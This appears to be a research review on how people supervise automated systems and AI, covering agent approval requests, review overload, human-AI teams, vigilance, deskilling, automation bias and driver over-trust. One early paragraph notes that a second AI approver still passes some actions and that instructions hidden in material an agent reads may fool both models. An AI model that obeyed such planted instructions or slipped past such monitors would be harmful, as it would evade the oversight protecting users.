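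The agent also stops to ask questions, more often than users interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Like Waymo's requests, these questions direct a person's attention to cases where the machine is uncertain, but they don't help with errors it makes confidently.

Asking for approval only when an action can't be undone would reduce the supervisor's workload. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents of many kinds, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 200 actions an hour would need approval once or twice an hour. However, Claude judged which actions were irreversible, and a mistake in that judgement would let a dangerous action through without approval.

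Another solution is to have a second AI model approve the agent's actions. The software developer Simon Willison considers this safer than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, though he points out that Anthropic's version would still have allowed 11% of the actions in the cases under discussion. He worries more about attackers who hide instructions in material that the agent reads. The second premise of the redundancy argument matters again here, because text that deceives one model may deceive another like it.

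### When review falls behind

The same problem arises when people check finished work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose management had told them to double their output with AI. Output meant pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code that a colleague normally reviews before they go in. The company reached its target after ten months. By then the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

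| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful reading and simply approved the rest. They are unlikely to have found time to read twice as much code just as carefully, although a silent approval can follow a careful reading.

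The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Perhaps the old reviews had caught few serious defects, the AI reviewers caught them instead, or the damage takes longer to appear. He and colleagues warn that reversals are a crude measure that misses many defects and code that works but is hard to maintain. They found no sudden drop in quality, which is reassuring about the short term, but they can't tell from their data how much protection the company lost when people stopped reading so much of its code.

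### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

Many studies show that people do better with AI than without it. To justify keeping a person involved, the two together should also do better than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that allowed both comparisons.

On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone, but fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect. The combination tended to fall short in tasks that required a decision, and did significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text. Adding the AI helped when people were better than the AI, but adding people made the results worse when the AI was better.

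Both averages can be true at once. Suppose an AI gets 90 cases out of 100 right and a person working alone gets 80. She sees the AI's answers and changes 12 of them, correcting 4 and spoiling 8. Together they get 86 right, more than she would alone but fewer than the AI would. She can improve on the AI's answers even if she is less accurate overall, as long as more than half of her changes are corrections.

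Later trials in medicine fit this pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a model released in 2023, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Most of this advantage disappeared when physicians used GPT-4, which suggests that they often didn't ask it the right questions or didn't accept its answers.

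A second trial by the same group, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), gave a better result for the combination. In it, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without, but about the same as GPT-4 alone, so there was no sign that the physicians improved on the AI's answers. Both trials used written cases, which leave out what a physician learns by examining a patient. They also used a model that is now far behind the best, and a stronger AI makes it harder for a person to correct more answers than she spoils.

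A Swedish breast cancer screening trial used AI risk scores to decide how many radiologists should read each scan. Normally two radiologists read every scan, but in the trial only the highest-scoring scans went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that among about 106,000 women, this approach found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual method, and reduced the number of readings by 44%. No group had its scans read by AI alone, so the trial doesn't show how much the radiologists added to what the AI could do by itself.

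## Why people monitor reliable machines badly

A supervisor matters most when the machine fails, because the supervisor then has to notice the failure and do the machine's work. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation makes people worse at both. She was writing mainly about the operators of chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that has the opposite result from the one people expect.

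### Bainbridge's argument

The argument has five steps:

- Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the others to a person.
- Her job then consists mainly of watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.
- People are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens.
- People lose skills and knowledge that they don't use.
- Someone who isn't controlling a process lacks a current picture of it.

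When the machine fails, the operator may therefore notice late, be out of practice and not know what state the process is in. Automation has made her less skilled than an ordinary operator, but she needs to be more skilled at that moment because emergencies tend to require unusual actions.

Bainbridge illustrates lost skill with studies of operators moving a process to a new level. Experienced operators do it smoothly with very few actions, while beginners overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. An experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may control the process like a beginner. She then has trouble telling whether the swings come from a fault or from her own handling.

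Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge also raises a problem that practice can't solve. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, an operator can't check its decisions as it makes them. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if human judgement wasn't good enough for the job, it isn't clear why anyone should trust hers over the computer's.

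The first two steps describe how engineers often work, and few people dispute them. The other three are claims about human psychology, and Bainbridge supports them mostly with observations from industry and short references to earlier research.

### Watching for rare events

The classic evidence on how well people keep watch comes from the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth studied how long airborne radar operators should work at a stretch. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test. People watched a pointer that moved around a blank white surface, one step every second. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or once in every 100 movements, and they had to report each skip.

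People watching for skips missed more of them after the first half hour, when detection fell by about 10%, and did not recover during the rest of a two-hour session. Those who took a 30-minute break after the first half hour recovered completely. Those who also had to listen for a telephone message did worse overall, but improved sharply when the message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Warning people to expect more skips at a certain time made no difference.

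The recovery after a break is good evidence that the unbroken watch caused the decline. But Bainbridge makes a stronger claim, that nobody can keep up effective visual attention to an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. A 10% fall is much less than a loss of effective attention, and the effect of the telephone message suggests that the watchers could have done better.

The test may understate the problem because a skip came every 100 seconds on average, while a car's automation may go for months without a serious failure. But it may also overstate the problem, since the task was meaningless and a supervisor who understands the process she monitors may find it easier to stay interested.

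A late-1970s study for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, used a more realistic task. Fifty-two people spent two hours watching a simulated radar display for a highly automated air traffic control system. The display always showed 16 targets, and ten times every half hour the characters next to one of them changed. People took longer to detect the changes as the session went on.

Bainbridge recommends an alarm wherever somebody has to notice a rare event quickly, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Some plants make operators write down readings at intervals to keep them attentive, but she remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

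### Situation awareness

Psychologists call a person's current picture of a process "situation awareness". In the usual definition, by the engineer Mica Endsley, it consists of perceiving what is relevant, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. A driver approaching a queue has situation awareness if she sees the brake lights, understands that the traffic has stopped, and expects to reach the queue in five seconds. Researchers often measure situation awareness by freezing a simulation, blanking the screens, and asking the person about the situation.

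In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects situation awareness. People did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision. The experimenters varied how much of the deciding the program did, then made it fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. People who had kept more control over the decisions were less affected.

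Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause is that people process information less actively when they only have to follow what a machine is doing. The slowdown appeared during a short experiment, too soon for anyone to have lost a skill through disuse, so it supports the fifth step of Bainbridge's argument independently of the fourth. The experiment doesn't show that low awareness caused the slow decisions, because people who found the task hard might have done badly on both measures.

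### What happens as machines do more

Linda Onnasch and her colleagues pooled 18 such experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher when the machine does more at one of the four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting) or also takes over a later stage.

Within each experiment, the researchers ranked the systems by degree of automation and by result, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 means that the score rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every increase.

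| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |

The first three correlations are statistically significant, and the one for workload falls just short. So more automation tends to help people while it works but leave them worse off when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

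The trade-off looked steepest where the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that spanned this change, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Apparently only two of the six measured performance after a failure, so the second figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The whole analysis also uses ranks, so it gives the direction of the effects but not their size, and a correlation of −0.34 could mean a delay of half a second or half a minute.

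In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that most of the participants were students doing laboratory tasks they had learned in a few hours. Only two of the 18 experiments tested professionals on something close to their real work. In one, with air traffic controllers, the degree of automation had no measurable effect on anything. The other, with airline pilots, measured only routine performance, which improved.

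The same researchers then tested the effect in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed nuclear operators worked in a full control-room simulator, where a computer helped them carry out procedures at four degrees of automation. More automation did not make them worse at handling failures, and by the study's measure it improved their situation awareness.

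Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, reply that the experiment didn't test what happens when automation fails, because a valve in the simulated plant stuck while the automation kept working. Better automated help with a stuck valve should make operators better at dealing with it. The awareness test asked which readings were important, which an operator could answer from general knowledge without knowing whether the valve was open. In their own ratings, the operators did report feeling further out of the loop with more automation.

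The reply is convincing about that experiment but does not answer the original objection, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces. The lumberjack effect is well supported for novices in laboratories, but for experts it is plausible and largely untested.

### Skills that pilots use less

Airline pilots are the usual example of lost skill, because on most flights they fly by hand for only a few minutes around take-off and landing. In 2014 Stephen Casner and his colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much of the automation was switched off.

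The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with flying by hand, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step in the route, or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

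Bainbridge had made the same distinction between manual and cognitive skills, though she expected both to fade. Casner's study was small and tested each pilot at only one point in their career, so it can show which skills were weak but not whether automation had weakened them. Some of the pilots may never have been good at navigating without a map.

### Endoscopists with and without AI

One before-and-after comparison comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

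In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies, and they used it or not depending on the date. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared 795 examinations from the three months before with 648 examinations without AI from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (confidence interval for the drop: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience.

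The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take other patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The second group of patients may have differed in unrecorded ways, or the endoscopists may have worked faster. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on how long each examination took, which can strongly affect detection. The two clinics with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls, as one would expect if their earlier rates were partly due to luck.

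Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If the AI did cause the fall, this seems a more likely explanation than lost skill. The endoscopists still did 47% of their examinations without AI, and it is hard to believe that three months of using AI for the rest would undo 28 years of experience. A loss of motivation and focus might also be easier to reverse.

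Two other studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The table gives the share of examinations in which the endoscopists found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

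| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced group's improvement with AI was statistically significant. The study had no control group, and three of the seven less experienced endoscopists did at most 25 examinations in the last phase. For the experienced group, the confidence interval allows a fall to about 23%, so the study doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. It also left out growths smaller than 5 millimetres, which a less attentive endoscopist might miss first, and in Poland the detection of advanced adenomas did not change.

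*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers a centre in Japan that put AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years and 4,712 matched examinations, detection without AI did not decline, and endoscopists who were good at the start got better. But the study covers only one centre, and the team included developers of the AI, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes. Together, the three studies give little reason to think that endoscopists suffer a lasting loss of skill within a few months or years, though the Polish result is a good reason to keep measuring their skill.

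### Is automation to blame?

The psychologist Donald Norman argued in 1990 that poor feedback is at fault, not automation itself. He compared a captain who hands control to the autopilot with one who hands it to the first officer. Both captains have stopped flying, but a first officer who has to correct the aircraft more and more will probably tell the captain.

His example was a China Airlines Boeing 747 that slowly lost power in one engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it reached its limit, and the crew had no time to work out what was wrong. The aircraft rolled and fell more than 30,000 feet before the crew regained control.

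Bainbridge had already warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way, and argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. She and Norman agree on that remedy. But poor feedback can't be the whole explanation, because the skips on Mackworth's clock were in plain view and people still missed more of them as time went on. Better feedback also doesn't help an operator who understands the problem but has forgotten how to solve it.

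More fundamentally, Hollnagel and Dekker object to treating people as unreliable machine parts. Real work never quite matches what designers and procedure writers imagined, and people close the gap by varying what they do. In an unusual situation, departing from the procedure can be safer than following it. Systems depend on this variability to work, so designers damage them by trying to eliminate it.

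In the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, software that the pilots had never heard of pushed the nose down. Boeing had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no training for the new model, so the crews had no chance to learn what they would face.

This is a good argument for keeping people in a system, but it hardly contradicts Bainbridge, who also found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. Operators can improvise well only if they know the process, so the more valuable their improvisation is, the more it matters if their knowledge fades. Hollnagel and Dekker don't estimate how often departures from procedure prevent accidents and how often they cause them, so it is hard to say how much variability designers should allow.

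### When a skill is worth losing

Even if every step of Bainbridge's argument is right, automation can still make things safer. Suppose an operator works 2,000 hours a year with a machine that fails every 500 hours. She faces four failures a year and mishandles 10% of them, causing 0.4 accidents a year. Engineers then make the machine ten times more reliable, so she sees a failure once every two and a half years. Out of practice, she mishandles half of them, but that causes 0.2 accidents a year, half as many as before. The accident rate would stay the same only if she mishandled every failure.

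The same reasoning applies to endoscopists if the AI is nearly always on. According to Zhou, a review of 44 trials found a detection rate of 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a later US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, in which 42 randomly chosen veterans' facilities received the AI. It raised detection at every level of endoscopist skill. An endoscopist whose detection rate rises eight percentage points with AI and falls six without it has a higher overall rate than before, unless the AI is off for more than 57% of her examinations.

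However, trials that compare AI with no AI at the same time can overstate the gain. In the Polish clinics, the detection rate after the AI arrived was 25.3% with it and 22.4% without. A trial would have credited the AI with an improvement of 2.9 points, although both rates were below the 28.4% from before. (The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% was not statistically significant after adjustment.)

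Whether a skill is safe to lose also depends on what happens when the machine stops. If its AI breaks down, a clinic can postpone a colonoscopy, but a pilot still has to land the plane. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. Where a failure develops within seconds and shutdown is impossible, she wants a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, she thinks they should not build the process.

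A silent failure is harder to plan for. If the AI misses a growth and gives no sign of trouble, only an endoscopist who is still looking carefully will find it, so she needs her skill even when the AI seems to be working.

### Practice and other remedies

Bainbridge's first suggestion for preserving skill is to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators would switch the process to manual.

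The evidence that such practice works is thin. The Polish and Japanese endoscopists all worked regularly without AI, and detection fell in one group and held steady in the other. In *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, 30 people ran a simulated control task that alternated between manual work and automation. The share of time the automation was on, which ranged from none to all, had little effect on situation awareness or performance, though it changed how hard the work felt. But this kind of experiment can't test whether practice preserves a skill over years.

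What people practise probably matters more than how long they practise. Since 2013, US regulators have encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, but Casner's results suggest that hand flying was the skill that had declined least. A pilot who steers by hand while following a map display still gets no practice at working out the plane's position.

If it isn't safe to practise on the real process, operators can use a simulator. Bainbridge thinks a primitive one is enough for learning how a process behaves, but that training fast reactions requires a realistic one, which is expensive. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies rather than responses to particular failures.

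Another approach is to change the amount of automation during the work. A review for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, calls this adaptive automation. The system adjusts how much it does when, for example, the operator's performance drops or her workload rises. Researchers have designed a version for air traffic controllers that hands tasks back to them when their brain activity indicates they are losing vigilance (*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers*). Giving extra work to an inattentive person is risky, so a system like this has to act well before the controller's attention is gone.

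Designers can also automate only the gathering and analysis of information and leave the choice of action to the person. Onnasch and her colleagues recommend this where people must be able to take over after a failure. It gives up some of the everyday benefit of automation for better performance when the automation fails, so it suits work in which failures are fairly common or very serious.

The evidence is clearest for breaks, since Mackworth's watchers recovered fully after half an hour's rest. Breaks are easy to arrange in a control room with two operators, but a driver alone in her car has nobody to take over.

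## Over-trust, complacency and automation bias

Mackworth's watchers missed signals they were trying to catch. People also miss a machine's failures because they have decided, often sensibly, that the machine doesn't need much watching. To see where that decision goes wrong, it helps to separate what a person believes about the machine from what she leaves to it and how often she checks it.

### Trust, reliance and checking

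The Department for Transport takes its definition of trust from a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See, who describe it as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve her goals "in a situation characterised by uncertainty and vulnerability". Trust is distinct from reliance, which is the behaviour of leaving tasks to the machine.

A person can over-trust a machine without over-relying on it, and the reverse. A driver may wrongly believe that her car will stop at red lights, but still brake for them out of habit. She over-trusts the car but doesn't over-rely on it. A nurse with too many patients may doubt an infusion pump but over-rely on it because she has no time to verify its doses. Teaching her about the pump's faults wouldn't help, because she would still lack the time to check.

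Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. They add that trust should be specific, differing between functions and changing with the conditions. A Mach-E driver has better grounds to expect her cruise control to slow down for a stationary car at 60 mph than at 70, because Ford designed it not to do so at 70. No single level of trust is right at both speeds.

The terms for this behaviour come from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's 1997 paper on how people use automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting automation that would help. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a task without considering the effect on the people who remain involved. One crash can involve both misuse and abuse, if a driver looks away from the road and the designers should have expected her to.

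### How often should a person check?

Checking a reliable machine less often is not in itself complacent. Suppose each check costs *C*, the machine fails *r* times an hour, and a failure does harm *D* for every hour that nobody notices it. If a person checks every *T* hours, a failure goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours on average, so

cost per hour = *C*/*T* + *rDT*/2

This is lowest when *T* = √(2*C*/*rD*). If a check costs 1 unit, the machine fails once in 1,000 hours and an unnoticed failure does 20 units of harm an hour, the operator should check every ten hours. If engineers make the machine 100 times more reliable, she should check only ten times less often, every 100 hours, so she is complacent if she stops checking altogether.

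The human factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argue that experimenters can't infer complacency from missed failures alone, because a person who misses a failure may still have been checking at the best possible rate. Experimenters have to work out how often she should have checked and compare this with how often she did.

The formula assumes that harm builds up gradually, which is more realistic for a chemical process than for a car. On a motorway, a driver may have only a few seconds between the automation's failure and a crash, and checking after that can't prevent it. A driver using Level 2 automation therefore has to watch the road almost continuously.

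At Level 3, the driver doesn't have to watch the road. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, cite an earlier study in which drivers directed 41% of their gaze at the road during automated driving, compared with 75% when driving themselves. Whether the lower figure shows complacency depends on which driving tasks the car is designed to handle.

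### Steady reliability makes failures harder to catch

In 1993 Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the experiment that led researchers to study complacency in the laboratory. Twenty-four people simultaneously did three computer tasks loosely based on flying: they kept a target centred with a joystick, managed fuel, and watched gauges for malfunctions. Automation handled the gauges but missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch.

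The automation's reliability stayed constant for half the participants, at either 87.5% or about 56%, and switched between these two levels every ten minutes for the others. Participants with the changing automation caught 82% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 33% for those with the constant automation.

When the gauges were the only task, people caught nearly all the malfunctions, whichever automation they had. Evidently they could see the malfunctions, but missed them in the other condition because they were attending to the joystick and the fuel. Moray and Inagaki's objection implies that this may have been a reasonable choice for some of them, because the experiment did not measure how often they looked at the gauges or calculate how often they should have.

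A later experiment avoids this problem. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey gave 24 people an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process, and recorded which readings they looked up before accepting a diagnosis. The researchers knew which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis. Participants typically looked up too few, so their checking was inadequate even when the aid was right.

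Driving assistance resembles the constant condition, except that serious failures are much rarer. Also, a driver with a phone within reach is seldom only supervising the car.

### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because she relies too much on the machine to alert her and it doesn't. In an error of commission, she complies too readily with a false alarm or other wrong advice from the machine.

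Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in 1999. Students did a simulated flying task in which they had to respond to events shown on gauges. Half had only the gauges, and the other half also had a computer aid that signalled when something needed a response. The researchers told this second group that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

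Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it responded correctly to 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it 65% of the time. They could have avoided every one of these errors by looking at the gauges, but having the aid made them less likely to use that information.

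The participants were students with little at stake, which is a reason for caution. But Mosier and her colleagues had found something similar among airline pilots a year earlier. In a simulator, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although other instruments showed no sign of a fire. In a questionnaire, the pilots said they would want more evidence than such a message before acting. Some falsely remembered seeing such evidence.

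### Doctors and wrong advice from AI

The same pattern appears when AI gives medical advice. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious they look. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

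| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The AI of 2023 is outdated, but the experiment tested the radiologists and would have come out the same way with any system they trusted. The experiment's main weakness is that nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion. If the 12 with wrong suggestions were harder than average, radiologists would have made more mistakes on them anyway, and the table would exaggerate the effect of the advice.

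In a larger experiment from the same year, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. The clinicians diagnosed 73% correctly without help. A good AI model raised this by about 3 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11. The harm from bad advice in this experiment was far larger than the benefit from good advice, so an AI would have to be right much more often than wrong to be worth consulting.

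Language models give their advice in fluent prose with reasons, which may make it more persuasive. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six written cases each, along with diagnostic advice from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. These physicians scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those whose advice was all correct. The difference was 14 percentage points after adjustment.

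All of the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. The training did not fully protect them from the AI's errors, though the trial can't show whether it helped, because there was no untrained group. The trial also had no group without AI. Some of the 14-point difference must come from correct advice helping the comparison group, so the errors probably did less than 14 points of harm.

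### Expertise, training and warnings

Expertise gives partial protection. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as inexperienced ones, but there were only five of them, and they still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. Expertise helps people notice wrong advice only if they examine the case themselves. The airline pilots may have done so badly with the false fire message because they skipped that step.

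Warnings have not worked well. Skitka's students relied too much on the aid even though they knew it made mistakes. In a follow-up study, she and her colleagues trained some participants specifically about automation bias, which reduced errors of commission but not of omission, plausibly because people can question wrong advice but have nothing to question when the aid misses a problem. Pairs were also as likely as people working alone to miss what the aid missed.

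In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians who saw explanations of the AI's output did not do significantly better with biased models than those who didn't. Each explanation was an image showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the AI, which could reveal, for example, that a biased model had focused on something irrelevant to the disease.

Experiencing an aid's failures works better than being told about them. In Bahner's experiment, half of the participants saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training, and they later checked significantly more than those whose aid had always been right in training. Even so, few of the participants who had seen failures checked everything they needed to. Skitka's group also found that students made fewer errors when they expected to have to justify their overall performance or accuracy. Both remedies change how much a person checks, which is a more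 promising target than her general beliefs about the machine.

### What drivers believe about their cars

The Department for Transport's review covers 59 studies of Level 2 systems, 30 of them on real roads. Most drivers trust these systems. In a Dutch survey of 1,137 users, 89% trusted their car to keep its speed and its distance from the car ahead, and 70% trusted it to stay in the middle of the lane. The systems usually do these things well, so this high trust may be justified.

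Drivers know much less about what the systems can't do. In a survey of more than 700 people, only 9% knew that Tesla's Autopilot could not accurately detect pedestrians at night. About 20% wrongly thought that drivers could take their hands off the wheel while Autopilot was on. Owners did no better than people who had never owned such a car. In another study, which compared partial automation with Level 4, only 10% of participants correctly understood both modes and what each required of the driver.

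Among 369 Canadian drivers, those who believed they understood their system trusted it more, but those who scored higher on a test of its capabilities did not. A driver's belief that she understands her car is therefore a poor guide to whether her trust matches what the car can do.

Experience generally raises trust, but the review's evidence is mixed on whether it makes trust better calibrated. In one study, people who drove a Level 2 car on the road afterwards trusted it less to handle rain, darkness or a deer, even though they had not encountered all of these on the drive. But in a survey of Autopilot users and non-users in China, people who had used the system for longer trusted it more than its abilities warranted. Both could be true of the same driver if a first drive corrects her unrealistic expectations and months of trouble-free driving then make her overconfident.

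Over-trust tends to affect how people behave at the wheel. In a study that recorded people's everyday driving, drivers with experience of Level 2 systems were nearly twice as likely to do something else, such as use a phone, when the system was on as when they were driving manually. People new to the systems did so less. In another study, however, drivers were slightly less inclined to text with the automation on. In a separate survey, 1% admitted to sleeping at least occasionally while using the automation.

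One study in the review attributes nearly 60% of safety-critical events, such as near-crashes, to drivers using the automation in ways its makers did not intend. Like the 94% figure for human error, this figure leaves out uneventful driving. If drivers misused the system 60% of the time, 60% of the events would involve misuse even if it added no risk.

The studies also share some weaknesses. Most had between 20 and 100 participants, only one took place in Britain, and they measured trust by asking people to rate it, often on a scale that does not closely match Lee and See's definition.

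### Four weeks with partial automation

An IIHS field trial shows how quickly drivers' habits can change. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) observed 29 people in three groups for four weeks. They recorded how often drivers were doing something else with their hands and eyes or had both hands off the wheel. The cars had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation system, which adds continuous lane centring.

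In the third and fourth weeks, drivers were more likely to do these things with Pilot Assist on than when driving manually. In two of the groups, the odds with Pilot Assist on were also higher than in the first two weeks. This matches an earlier trial by the institute and suggests that drivers learn to pay less attention as the system proves reliable.

The third group surprised the researchers because its nine members were highly distracted with Pilot Assist from the start. Reagan and colleagues suggest that they may have driven a great deal in conditions where the system works well, and so reached the same point within days. That would fit the learning explanation, but these nine people may also have been more relaxed about the rules. It is hard to tell with groups this small. The trial also recorded only behaviour, not crashes. The researchers see the early distraction as a stronger reason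 to have the car monitor the driver's attention.

### Smooth performance and product names

A driver learns little about rare failures from her own experience. Suppose her car's automation makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours and she uses it for 300 hours a year. On average, she would have to drive for 33 years to see one. After a first year without a mistake, she can conclude with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic that applies to audits, only that mistakes happen less than once in 100 hours. A system that fails once every 200 hours would be very dangerous to leave unsupervised, but she would have a good chance of using it for several months without seeing a failure.

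Smooth automated steering makes over-trust worse because smoothness is a sign of quality in human drivers. A person who holds the centre of the lane through every bend is probably also watching the traffic ahead. But a lane-centring system can steer smoothly and still fail to recognise a stopped lorry, because steering and recognising obstacles are separate abilities. According to the Department for Transport, some participants in one American road study found the steering so effective that they thought they didn't need to intervene.

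A system's name also affects what people expect of it. In 2020 the IIHS published a survey of about 2,000 drivers, who were told the names of five Level 2 systems but not who made them. When asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names.

In an experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, all participants used the same system. Some learned about it as "AutonoDrive", with an introduction that emphasised what it could do, and others as "DriveAssist", with an introduction that emphasised its limits. Afterwards, 42% of the AutonoDrive group overestimated the system's abilities, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. The introductions differed as well as the names, so the name alone may have had a smaller effect.

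The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) took Tesla to an administrative court over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also objected to an advertised description of trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV argued that the advertising implied the cars could drive themselves, which they could not.

Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names for years and implicitly approved them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023). It also argued that the state's advertising rules restricted truthful speech that the US Constitution protects.

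A judge ruled against Tesla in November 2025 and proposed suspending its licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The California DMV adopted the decision in December, but it dropped the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of the word "Autopilot" before it would suspend sales (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla had by then renamed its more advanced system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February, the DMV confirmed that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, so it imposed no suspension (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

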